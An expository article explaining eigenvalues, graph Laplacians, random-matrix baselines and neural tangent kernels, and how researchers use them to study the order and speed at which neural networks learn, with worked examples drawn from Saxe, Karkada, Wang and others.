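# Eigenvalues and graph Laplacians as tools for studying how neural networks learn

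## Eigenvalues, graphs and the matrices found in a neural network

Spectral analysis of neural networks uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of matrices to study how a network learns. The matrix may hold the network's weights, the curvature of its training objective, the correlations in its internal activity, or the links of a graph built from the training data. Researchers split the matrix into directions (the eigenvectors), each with a strength (its eigenvalue), and test whether the eigenvalues track, for example, the order in which the network learns the parts of a task or how well it performs on new data. The mathematics is standard and mostly old, but it is still unclear what a set of eigenvalues shows about a network's behaviour.

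### A network and its training

A neural network turns an input, written as a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list (a vector) by a table of numbers, its weight matrix W, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting vector is the layer's activation, or the network's representation of the input at that depth. If a layer takes in 1,000 numbers and puts out 4,000, W has 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes four million adjustable weights. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one activation vector per token. They also contain attention layers, which mix the vectors of different tokens in proportions that the model recomputes for each text. The table of these proportions is called an attention map.

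Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves all the weights a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the vector of all the weights, L(θ) is the loss, ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Calculating the slopes over the whole training set takes too much computation, so each step normally uses a random batch of examples.

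### Eigenvalues and singular values

The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) changes the direction of most vectors it multiplies. For example, it sends (3, 1) to (7, 5). But it sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which has the same direction, and it leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two vectors are eigenvectors of M, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. In general, an eigenvector of a square matrix A is a nonzero vector v with Av = λv for some number λ, which is its eigenvalue. The full set of eigenvalues is the spectrum, which papers usually draw as a histogram.

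Eigenvectors are useful because M acts on each of them separately. The vector (3, 1) is 2·(1, 1) plus 1·(1, −1). M triples the (1, 1) part and leaves the (1, −1) part unchanged, which gives (7, 5), as before. Researchers call an eigenvector's direction a mode when they treat it as a separate component of what a network learns.

A network with only two weights and a bowl-shaped loss, ½θᵀMθ, shows why eigenvalues matter for training. The gradient is Mθ, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the part of θ along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error along (1, 1), where λ = 3, shrinks by 30% per step and halves in two steps, while the error along (1, −1), where λ = 1, shrinks by 10% per step and takes seven steps to halve. Real losses are more complicated, but this is the basic reason eigenvalues can indicate how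 quickly different parts of the error will shrink.

M is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged, and symmetric matrices always have real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. Weight matrices are rarely symmetric and often not even square, so singular values are the right tool for them. The singular values of a matrix W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which is always symmetric. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so the singular values of W are about 6.71 and 2.24. W stretches the input direction (1, 1) by 6.71 and the direction (1, −1) by 2.24, and the two outputs, (3, 9) and (3, −1), are again perpendicular. The eigenvalues of W itself are 3 and 5, so even the larger one understates how much W can lengthen a vector.

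Every matrix is a sum of simple pieces. Each piece takes the part of the input along one direction, scales it by a singular value, and sends it out along another direction. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the matrix acts mainly along a few directions. The effective rank, introduced later, counts these directions.

Eigenvectors are not unique. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and if two eigenvalues are equal, any perpendicular pair of vectors in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors will serve equally well. Nearly equal eigenvalues also cause trouble in numerical computation. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026), which computes eigenvalues to a tolerance of 0.001 in most of its runs, warns that eigenvectors may be unreliable when their eigenvalues are closer together than that. Comparing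 single eigenvectors between two models, or between two moments of one training run, is therefore safe only when their eigenvalues are well separated from neighbouring ones.

### Graphs, Laplacians and energy

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them, and each edge may have a weight that represents the strength of the link. In the adjacency matrix A, the entry in row i and column j is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, or zero if there is no edge. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A.

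For four nodes in a row, each linked to the next with weight 1, the degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and L has the rows

(1, −1, 0, 0)
(−1, 2, −1, 0)
(0, −1, 2, −1)
(0, 0, −1, 1)

Now put a number on every node and call the resulting vector f a signal. Multiplying f by L gives, at each node, the weighted sum of the differences between that node and its neighbours. Multiplying by f once more gives the Dirichlet energy:

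fᵀLf = sum over edges of wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The signal (1, 2, 3, 4) on the path has energy 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The same numbers in the order (1, 4, 2, 3) have energy 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. A signal with low energy has similar values at linked nodes and is called smooth.

Smoothness depends on both the signal and the graph. In *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012) placed the same signal on three graphs with the same nodes but different edges, and got energies of 0.14, 1.31 and 1.81. Whether a network's representations are found to be smooth can therefore depend heavily on which graph the researcher chooses.

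Conventions differ between papers. The sums here count each edge once. *Graph Memory* (2026) sums over all ordered pairs of nodes and halves the result, which gives the same number. *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies* (2022) divides each node's value by the square root of its degree before taking differences, which gives a different quantity. There is also no agreed convention for which matrix is called "the" graph Laplacian, as von Luxburg (2007) points out in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*.

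The normalised Laplacian is I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. Normalising keeps nodes with very many edges from dominating the result. It also keeps the eigenvalues between 0 and 2, which makes graphs of different sizes easier to compare. For the four-node path, the formula in *Bipartition of graphs based on the normalized cut and spectral methods* (2012) gives eigenvalues of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. However, a constant signal no longer has zero energy unless all degrees are equal. On the path, (1, 1, 1, 1) has a normalised energy of about 0.17.

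The related matrix D⁻¹A gives the probability that a random walker at node i steps next to node j. Its eigenvalues are 1 minus those of the normalised Laplacian, so the eigenvectors that describe smooth signals on the graph also describe slow mixing in the random walk.

### Why low eigenvectors vary smoothly

*Information Design for Adaptive Organizations* (2025), an economics paper about coordination between agents, happens to list the exact spectrum of the four-node path. With the eigenvectors scaled to length 1, it is:

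| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Sign changes along the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586 | (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| 2 + √2 ≈ 3.414 | (0.271, −0.653, 0.653, −0.271) | 3 |

The pattern is general. Among all signals of length 1, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the one with the least energy, and its eigenvalue is that energy. A constant signal has no differences across edges, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The next eigenvector has the least energy among signals perpendicular to the constant one, the next has the least among those perpendicular to both, and so on up. Eigenvectors low in the list are smooth because this minimisation defines them. (If a graph falls into k disconnected pieces, a signal can be constant on each piece separately at no cost, so the eigenvalue 0 appears k times.)

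Splitting a signal into these eigenvectors is like splitting a sound into frequencies. Both example signals have the same average, and their squared deviations from it add up to 5 in each case. For (1, 2, 3, 4), the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.586 accounts for 4.97 of that 5. For (1, 4, 2, 3), the same eigenvector accounts for 0.59, and the most jagged eigenvector accounts for 3.41. Multiplying each eigenvector's share by its eigenvalue and adding the results gives the signals' energies, 3 and 14.

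The analogy with frequency is exact for a path, whose Laplacian eigenvectors are the cosine waves used in the JPEG image format, according to *How can we naturally order and organize graph Laplacian eigenvectors?* (2018). The same paper warns against carrying the analogy too far. On a grid seven nodes wide and three high, sorting by eigenvalue mixes horizontal and vertical waves in a single list, which hides the fact that the grid has two dimensions. The slowest vertical wave, with eigenvalue 1.0, comes after two horizontal ones, with eigenvalues 0.198 and 0.753. "Low-frequency" has still become the standard shorthand for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) uses it in this sense for language models given a random walk over a graph of words.

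### Cutting a graph and drawing it

The eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue is called the Fiedler vector, after Miroslav Fiedler, the Czech mathematician whose 1973 paper used that eigenvalue to measure how well connected a graph is. On the four-node path, the Fiedler vector is positive on the two left nodes and negative on the two right ones, so splitting the nodes by sign cuts the path at the middle edge.

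Dividing a graph into two parts by cutting as little edge weight as possible often separates a single node from the rest. A better target is to minimize RatioCut, which divides the cut weight by the number of nodes in each part and adds the two results. On a path of four nodes joined by edges of weight 1, cutting the middle edge scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while cutting off an end node scores 1 + 1/3.

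Von Luxburg's derivation restates this problem in terms of energy. If one part has a nodes and the other has b, the derivation assigns the value √(b/a) to every node in the first part and −√(a/b) to every node in the second. This signal sums to zero, its squared length equals the number of nodes n, and its energy is exactly n times the RatioCut. Finding the best cut therefore means finding the lowest-energy signal of this two-valued kind, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for that. Without the two-value restriction, the solution is the Fiedler vector. On the path, the two-valued signal (1, 1, −1, −1) has energy 4, while the relaxed solution (1.31, 0.54, −0.54, −1.31) has energy 2.34, and its signs give the same cut.

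Spectral clustering extends this to k groups. The usual method builds a graph that links similar data points, computes the k eigenvectors of its Laplacian with the lowest eigenvalues, and describes each data point by its k entries in those eigenvectors. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the points in this new space, where the clusters tend to be far easier to tell apart. In von Luxburg's toy example, 200 numbers come from a mixture of four bell curves. If the graph links each point to its ten nearest neighbours, the four clusters are disconnected from one another and the eigenvalue 0 appears four times. The eigenvalue 0 appears only once when the graph links every pair of points, and the next three eigenvectors then contain the information about the clusters. The method recovers the right groups with either graph.

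The method can also produce a cut much worse than the best one. Von Luxburg describes the "cockroach graph", a ladder with 4k nodes and some of its rungs missing. The best balanced cut goes across the ladder and severs two edges. The signs of the Fiedler vector instead split the ladder lengthwise, severing k edges, which makes the RatioCut k/2 times worse. Her conclusion that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" on the quality of the relaxed solution is too strong. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) calls her tutorial a very good overview but says that some of its claims about such guarantees are incorrect. Cheeger's inequality, the classical result, gives a guarantee for a slightly different procedure, which tries every threshold along the Fiedler vector of the normalised Laplacian and keeps the best cut. This guarantee is loose, since the bound grows with the square root of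 the eigenvalue.

Spectral embedding uses the same coordinates to draw the graph. It takes the eigenvectors with the k smallest nonzero eigenvalues and places node i at the point formed by their i-th entries (Cui and Tam, 2025, *Beyond the Laplacian*). In one dimension, the path's nodes sit at 0.653, 0.271, −0.271 and −0.653, in the right order but with the end gaps narrower than the middle one. In two dimensions, they sit at (0.653, 0.5), (0.271, −0.5), (−0.271, −0.5) and (−0.653, 0.5), so a straight chain is drawn as an arch. A curve in a plot of a network's representations may therefore reflect only a chain.

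The choice of matrix matters too. Cui and Tam recount a finding by Priebe and colleagues that embeddings from the Laplacian and from the adjacency matrix bring out different structures, both present in the same graph. The Laplacian embeddings show communities, meaning groups with many links inside and few between, while the adjacency embeddings show a well-connected core and its periphery.

### What pure noise looks like

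Before reading anything into the singular values of a trained weight matrix, one needs to know what an untrained one looks like. Let W have N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance σ²/N. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W. As the matrix grows with the ratio Q = N/M held fixed, their histogram settles on the density

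ρ(λ) = Q/(2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

between two edges,

λ± = σ² (1 ± 1/√Q)²

and on zero outside them. For a layer with 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns and entries of variance 1/N, σ² is 1 and Q is 4, so the edges are (1 − ½)² = 0.25 and (1 + ½)² = 2.25. The singular values themselves run from 0.5 to 1.5. A matrix of pure noise thus stretches some directions three times as much as others, and a spread of that size is no sign of learning.

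Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, take this curve as the baseline and interpret departures from it as structure that training has added to the weights. But the law assumes entries without extreme outliers, and Martin and Mahoney list kinds of heavy-tailed random matrix whose spectra have no upper edge, so a large eigenvalue can also come from heavy-tailed noise. A learned direction may also be too weak to produce an eigenvalue beyond the edge. In the 4,000-by-1,000 case, a single direction added to the noise must have a strength above about 0.71 to do so.

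### Matrices too large to store

Some matrices used to study neural networks are enormous. The Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the loss, has one row and one column for every weight in the network. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) studies ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million weights, whose Hessian would have some 5 × 10¹⁴ entries and fill about two petabytes. Multiplying that Hessian by a given vector takes only two passes of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, and no more memory than computing a gradient. On an Apple processor with a batch of 128 images, one product took about five seconds.

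The Lanczos method starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by the matrix, each time removing the part of the result that lies along the earlier vectors. The coefficients from m rounds form a small m-by-m matrix whose largest eigenvalues closely approximate those of the original matrix.

The results are reliable for the extreme eigenvalues but give much less information about any particular eigenvalue in the middle of the spectrum. Researchers often estimate the Hessian from a batch of examples, as in the ResNet-50 case, and the eigenvalues then describe the loss on that batch.

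### The matrices and graphs in use

Researchers have applied these tools to different kinds of matrices and graphs. Some can be computed from the network's weights alone, while others also depend on the examples passed through the network, so their spectra reflect both. The neural tangent kernel, for instance, measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another, so computing it requires a set of examples.

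| Matrix or graph | What it is made from | Needs data? | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output correlations; neural tangent kernel | Training examples; for the kernel, also the network's gradients | Yes | Which modes does the network learn first, and how fast? |
| Hessian | Second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights | Yes | How sharply does the loss curve, and what learning rate can training stand? |
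| Weight matrix, as a distribution | All singular values of one layer | No | Does the shape of the histogram predict how good the model is? |
| Weight matrix, as single directions | Individual singular directions of one layer | Not to compute, but to test their effect | What changes in the model's behaviour when one direction goes? |
| Activation covariance | Activations over many inputs | Yes | How many directions do the representations use as training proceeds? |
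| Graph of training pairs | Examples as nodes, with edges between those that training treats as related | Yes | Does training recover the graph's eigenvectors? |
| Graph memorised in weights | Facts linking pairs of items, which the model learns in training | Yes, the list of links | Do the learned vectors lie where a spectral embedding would put them? |
| Graph given in a prompt | A random walk over words, inside the model's input | Yes, the prompt | Do the representations take on the shape of the graph? |
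| Graph formed by the weights | Neurons as nodes, connection strengths as edges | No | Does the network divide into modules? |
| Attention map | Tokens as nodes, attention proportions as edges | Yes, a new graph for every text | Can its spectrum tell false answers from true ones? |

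## Two solvable models in which modes are learned in order

Gradient descent on the two-weight bowl ½θᵀMθ splits into independent modes because the gradient is linear in the weights. In a real network, the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the other layers, so the modes are harder to separate. The mathematics stays manageable in two simplified networks, one with two layers and no nonlinear function between them, and one so wide that no single weight has to change much. In both, a spectrum determines the order in which the network learns the modes, and we can calculate when it learns each one.

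### A two-layer network without nonlinearities

Without the nonlinear function, a two-layer network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how training proceeds. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli first worked out exact solutions for such networks in 2013, and in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) they used them to model how children acquire categories. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and must produce its features, such as "can fly".

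If the learning rate is small, the weights barely change during one pass through the data, and the average of many steps follows

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)
τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here t is the number of passes through the training data, and τ is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of examples. Σ is the input-output correlation matrix, which holds the average product of each output feature with each input. The equations assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Inputs meet this condition, up to a common scale, if each item has its own input unit that is 1 for that item and 0 for all others.

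Σ is a sum of modes, each with a singular value s, an input direction and an output direction. Suppose that W₁ passes a mode's input direction to the hidden layer with strength c, that W₂ passes it on to the output direction with strength d, and that the modes do not mix. Each mode then has its own pair of equations:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)
τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The network as a whole carries the mode with strength a = cd, and the product rule gives τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a). When both layers start from small weights, c and d are roughly equal, so c² and d² are both about a. This leaves

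τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

which has the solution

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. The curve is S-shaped. While a is tiny it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, which looks like no progress at all on an ordinary plot, and then it climbs quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half of its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

For a₀ = 0.001, two modes with singular values 4 and 1 reach these milestones:

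| Singular value | 10% of final strength | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76τ | 1.04τ | 1.31τ |
| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

At 2τ, the strong mode has reached more than 99.9% of its final strength and the weak mode only 5%, so the loss falls in steps. The part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to the sum of (s − a)² over the modes, so the strong mode accounts for 16/17 of the achievable improvement. This removable part drops by about 94% at around 1τ, plateaus, and then drops by the small remainder. Someone who stopped on the plateau would miss the weak mode.

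Smaller starting weights make the steps sharper relative to the total training time, because they delay each mode's rise without slowing it. If a₀ falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the weak mode takes 6.9τ instead of 3.45τ to reach the halfway point, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ.

A network with a single weight matrix does not learn its modes in order. The strength b of each mode obeys τ db/dt = s − b, so from a start near zero every mode reaches half its final strength after about 0.69τ, whatever its singular value s. The order comes from depth, because each layer learns a mode at a rate proportional to that mode's strength in the other layer.

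### Broad distinctions before fine ones

One of Saxe and colleagues' training sets has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and seven features. All four items share one feature, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one of its own. Up to a common factor, the singular values are √7 ≈ 2.65, √3 ≈ 1.73, 1 and 1. The network learns the modes in descending order of singular value. The first mode represents what all the items have in common, the second separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

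Because the modes are learned in order, the network can temporarily make an error that no training example contained. Suppose a feature is 1 for items that can fly and 0 for items that cannot. For the salmon, the first two modes each contribute +0.25 to this feature when fully learned, and the canary-salmon mode contributes −0.5. These contributions cancel by the end of training, but the positive ones are learned first. With these singular values and a₀ = 0.001, the network's output for this feature rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then falls back to zero. The total error over all items and features never rises during training. Saxe and colleagues compare the temporary error to false beliefs that young children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones, and prove that a single-matrix network cannot produce this rise and fall.

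To show that the order does not depend on the toy table, they analyse data generated by a branching process. A feature starts at the root of a tree with the value +1 or −1 and passes down the branches, flipping its sign on each branch with a small probability. The items are the leaves, so two items with a recent common ancestor share most of their features. With eight leaves, three levels of two-way branching and a flip probability of 0.15, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix between items are 1.50 for the split at the root, 1.01 for the splits at the next level and 0.51 for the splits between neighbouring leaves. The singular values that set the learning speed are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, so the finest distinctions take about 1.7 times as long to learn as the broadest, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In deeper trees with constant branching, the learning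 time grows exponentially with the level.

The network learns categories in order of their singular values, and the broadest categories do not always have the largest ones. For data with a regular tree structure, a category's eigenvalue is the total similarity of one member to its own category minus its total similarity to one sibling category. Suppose eight items form four pairs, with a similarity of 0.6 inside a pair, −0.2 between the two pairs in the same half of the tree, and 0 between the halves. The split between the halves then has eigenvalue 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, and the split between neighbouring pairs has 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, so the network learns the intermediate level first. Saxe and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of the finding that people often learn "bird" more easily than either "animal" or "robin".

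A category can also be too faint to learn. They consider a table of N_o items by N_f features that is random except for one block of K_o items and K_f features, where the features are more common than elsewhere. Whether the network finds the block depends only on

C = SNR · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

where SNR measures how far the frequency of features in the block stands out from the background. Below C = 1, in the limit of large tables, the leading singular directions have no overlap with the category at all. This is the threshold that a direction added to a random matrix must pass before it produces an eigenvalue beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge. For 1,000 items, 1,600 features, a block of 40 by 40 and an SNR of 1, C is about 1.26, and Saxe and colleagues describe such a category as "easily learned". That is generous. Their own formula gives a squared overlap of 0.19 between the learned feature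 direction and the true one, which is a correlation of about 0.43.

### From a graph to the order of learning

The same model directly links a graph to what a network learns from data the graph generated. The graph's nodes are the items, and each feature is random, with neighbouring items tending to have similar values. Saxe and colleagues draw a feature's values across the nodes from a Gaussian distribution whose inverse covariance matrix is L + I/σ², where L is the graph Laplacian. A feature f is less probable the higher its Dirichlet energy fᵀLf, so most features are smooth on the graph. The I/σ² term limits how large the values can grow.

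Adding a multiple of the identity to a matrix, or inverting the result, changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. With enough features, the item directions that the network learns are therefore exactly the eigenvectors of L, and an eigenvector with Laplacian eigenvalue μ has a singular value proportional to

1/√(μ + 1/σ²)

Modes with small μ have large singular values, so the network learns them early. The four-node path has eigenvalues 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. If 1/σ² = 0.09, the singular values are in the ratio 3.33 : 1.22 : 0.69 : 0.53. The network first learns what all four items share, then the gradual change from one end of the path to the other, and last the pattern that varies most between neighboring nodes.

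Different graphs give different families of modes. On a ring, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. Saxe and colleagues simulated a ring of 20 items, and with their edge weights, the singular value of the lowest-frequency wave is about four times that of the highest-frequency wave. The modes of large grids are also close to waves. The modes of trees are wavelets, functions that contrast one branch with its sibling and are zero everywhere else. They are not eigenvectors of the whole tree's Laplacian, because the items sit only at the leaves and the branching points are hidden nodes.

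The hidden layer takes on the same geometry. Up to a rotation of the whole layer, the hidden vector of item i at time t has the coordinate √a(t)·vᵢ for each mode, where vᵢ is the item's entry in that mode's eigenvector. This is a spectral embedding in which each axis grows from zero as the network learns its mode. Items on a ring start at a single point and spread into a circle once the network has learned the two lowest-frequency waves.

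### What the linear solution takes for granted

The solution requires a small learning rate, whitened inputs, layers of roughly equal strength, and modes that hardly mix at the start. Small random initial weights nearly meet the last two conditions, but large ones do not, and the difference persists to the end of training.

Saxe and colleagues trained four networks on the four-item data, two from very small initial weights and two from large ones. All four learned the same mapping from items to features. The similarities between the items' hidden vectors were nearly identical in the two networks with small initial weights, but differed between the two with large ones. This is possible because replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the network's output unchanged. When training starts from small weights, Q is close to a rotation, which preserves all similarities,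 but when it starts from large weights, Q can stretch some hidden directions and shrink others. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and have different hidden-layer spectra, which matters when trying to infer a network's function from the spectrum of its representations.

As evidence that the results carry over to nonlinear networks, Saxe and colleagues visually compare their calculated trajectories with a plot from an earlier simulation of a multilayer nonlinear network. That network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another. The resemblance is striking but qualitative, and both networks learned from cleanly hierarchical data.

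### A network wide enough to have a fixed kernel

The second model keeps the nonlinearities and removes the difficulty in another way. Let f(x) be a network's output for input x, and let rⱼ be the error on training example j, its output minus the correct answer. For a loss of half the sum of squared errors, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η Σⱼ rⱼ∇f(xⱼ). To first order, this changes the output on example i by −η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼrⱼ, where

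Kᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

This is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. If two examples call for similar weight changes, their entry in K is large. In continuous time, the vector of errors obeys

dr/dt = −K r

The equation holds for any network, but K normally changes as the weights do. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, K hardly changes, because each of the many weights needs to move only slightly to fit the data and the gradients stay close to their starting values. Theorists call this lazy training. With K fixed, the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−λt), independently of the other parts. It halves in 0.69 units of time when λ is 1, and in 69 units when λ is 0.01.

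The two-layer linear network fits the same scheme, except that its kernel grows during training. The equation τ da/dt = 2a(s − a) gives the error s − a a decay rate of 2a/τ, so 2a acts as the kernel eigenvalue for that mode. It grows from near zero to 2s, which makes the learning curve S-shaped rather than exponential. The single-matrix network has a fixed kernel, and whitened inputs make all of its eigenvalues equal, so it learns every mode at the same rate.

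The two models also differ in what determines the order. In the linear network with whitened inputs, it depends entirely on the targets, because the singular values are those of the correlations between inputs and outputs. A fixed kernel depends only on the inputs and the architecture, so the targets determine how much of the error lies along each eigenvector but not how quickly that part of the error shrinks.

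### Which functions a fixed kernel favours

For kernels used in practice, the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues tend to be smooth functions of the input. This is the usual explanation of spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit the broad shape of a function before its fine details. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple formula for the eigenvalues that shows why smoother functions tend to have larger ones.

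When the inputs are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance γ, and the Gaussian kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²) is much wider than the data, the kernel is approximately a series in powers of xx′/σ². Each power contributes far less variation than the one before, so the first mode is the constant function and the second is x. The third is x² with its overlap with the constant removed, which is x² − γ up to scale. Repeating this for higher powers gives the Hermite polynomials, and the eigenvalue for degree k is about (γ/σ²)ᵏ. With σ² = 10γ, the eigenvalues are roughly 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so each extra degree takes about ten times longer to learn.

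Real inputs have many dimensions with unequal variances. Let γ₁, γ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, and consider a polynomial with degree αᵢ along the i-th eigenvector. Its predicted kernel eigenvalue is

λ = c_k · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …

where k is the total degree and the coefficient c_k depends on the kernel and on the typical length of the input vectors. So smoothness is only half of the matter. Suppose that c_k falls tenfold with each degree, and that two directions have variances of 1 and 0.05. A quadratic function of the first direction then has twice the eigenvalue of a linear function of the second (0.01 against 0.005, relative to c₀), and the network fits the curved function first. Whether a function counts as simple depends on how the data vary.

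Karkada and colleagues call the formula an ansatz, an educated guess at the form of a solution. They prove it for Gaussian data in two limits, one where the kernel becomes very wide and one where the coefficients c_k fall off very fast. For real data, they treat it as a claim to test.

### How many examples a mode needs

Eigenvalues also govern how much a network with a fixed kernel learns from a limited number of examples. Train it to completion on n examples, without label noise and without a ridge, which is a penalty on large weights. On average it then recovers mode i to the fraction

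λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

and the single number κ is fixed by the condition that these fractions, summed over all modes, equal n. Several research groups arrived at equations of this kind between 2001 and 2021. In effect, n examples buy n modes' worth of learning, and the network spends most of it on the modes with large eigenvalues. κ is the cut-off. Modes well above it come through almost whole, and modes well below it hardly register.

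Consider ten modes with eigenvalue 1 and ninety with eigenvalue 0.01:

| Examples | κ | Fraction of each strong mode | Fraction of each weak mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

Ten examples would determine the ten strong modes exactly if there were no others. But the ninety weak modes together take up about 2.6 of the ten examples, because so few examples cannot determine which mode produced the labels. With 50 examples, the network has learned the strong modes almost completely and the weak ones less than halfway. The learning curve (test error against number of examples) therefore drops early for a target function made of strong modes, while a target made of weak modes needs far more data.

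Applying the formula to a real dataset used to require building the kernel matrix for a large sample and computing its eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues avoid this by computing the covariance matrix of the inputs, inserting its eigenvalues into their formula, and estimating how much of the target lies along each Hermite polynomial. When the data are not quite Gaussian, the polynomials overlap and simple projections count the shared part more than once, so the method first makes the polynomials orthogonal on the sample, in order of degree. Estimating the target's components requires the labels, so the "raw data statistics" in the paper's title include them, but the same estimates work for every kernel.

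The predicted learning curves closely follow the measured ones on CIFAR-5m (a large set of small images), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The targets included artificial polynomials and real labels reduced to two classes. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the theory also predicted how many examples are needed to reach a given error, including the constant factors that most theories leave unspecified.

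Karkada and colleagues also deliberately made the method fail. It fails when the kernel is too narrow for the data, because each power in the series no longer dominates the next. For some kernels, including the neural tangent kernel of a standard network, it is less accurate when the data vary along only a few directions. It also needs roughly Gaussian data, and its predictions agree best with results on CIFAR, followed by SVHN, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and tabular data. The theory works better on complicated images than on simple datasets because combining many varied pixels makes the distribution more Gaussian.

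### When the kernel moves

All of this describes kernel regression, and a practical network follows it only while its kernel stays fixed. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, tested how much depends on that condition. They trained a two-layer network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 artificial examples with 1,000 input dimensions. The target was mostly a nonlinear function of one hidden direction, plus a small quadratic term and some noise. They changed only the training method between runs and compared the results with regression on the untrained network's kernel.

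| Training | Learning rate | Test error | Spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the initial kernel | – | 0.319 | – |
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5.0 | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| Gradient descent on random batches | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| Gradient descent on random batches | 22 | 0.238 | One new outlying eigenvalue |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |

Training with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, beat the fixed kernel by a wide margin, as did the large-step run. The spectra changed in both runs. In the large-step run, the eigenvector of the new outlier lined up with the hidden direction in the target. The network had adapted its kernel to the task, which researchers call feature learning. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, when width, data and input dimension grow together, regression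 on the initial kernel can learn only the linear part of a target. This helps explain why the fixed kernel stalls on this task.

The spectra of the small-step runs hardly changed, as the theory predicts, but their test errors were worse than the kernel's. A trained network therefore does not necessarily perform at least as well as the kernel. These results come from one artificial task, but Wang and colleagues report similar changes in spectra for conventional networks on real data.

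A kernel that changes during training does not necessarily change the order of learning. Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer nonlinear networks in the feature-learning regime, each on a single Hermite polynomial of Gaussian data or of CIFAR-5m images, and measured how long each took to reach an error of 0.1. The polynomial's kernel eigenvalue predicted this time well. Because each network learned only one polynomial, the experiment compares speeds across separate runs and does not show what happens when several modes compete within one network.

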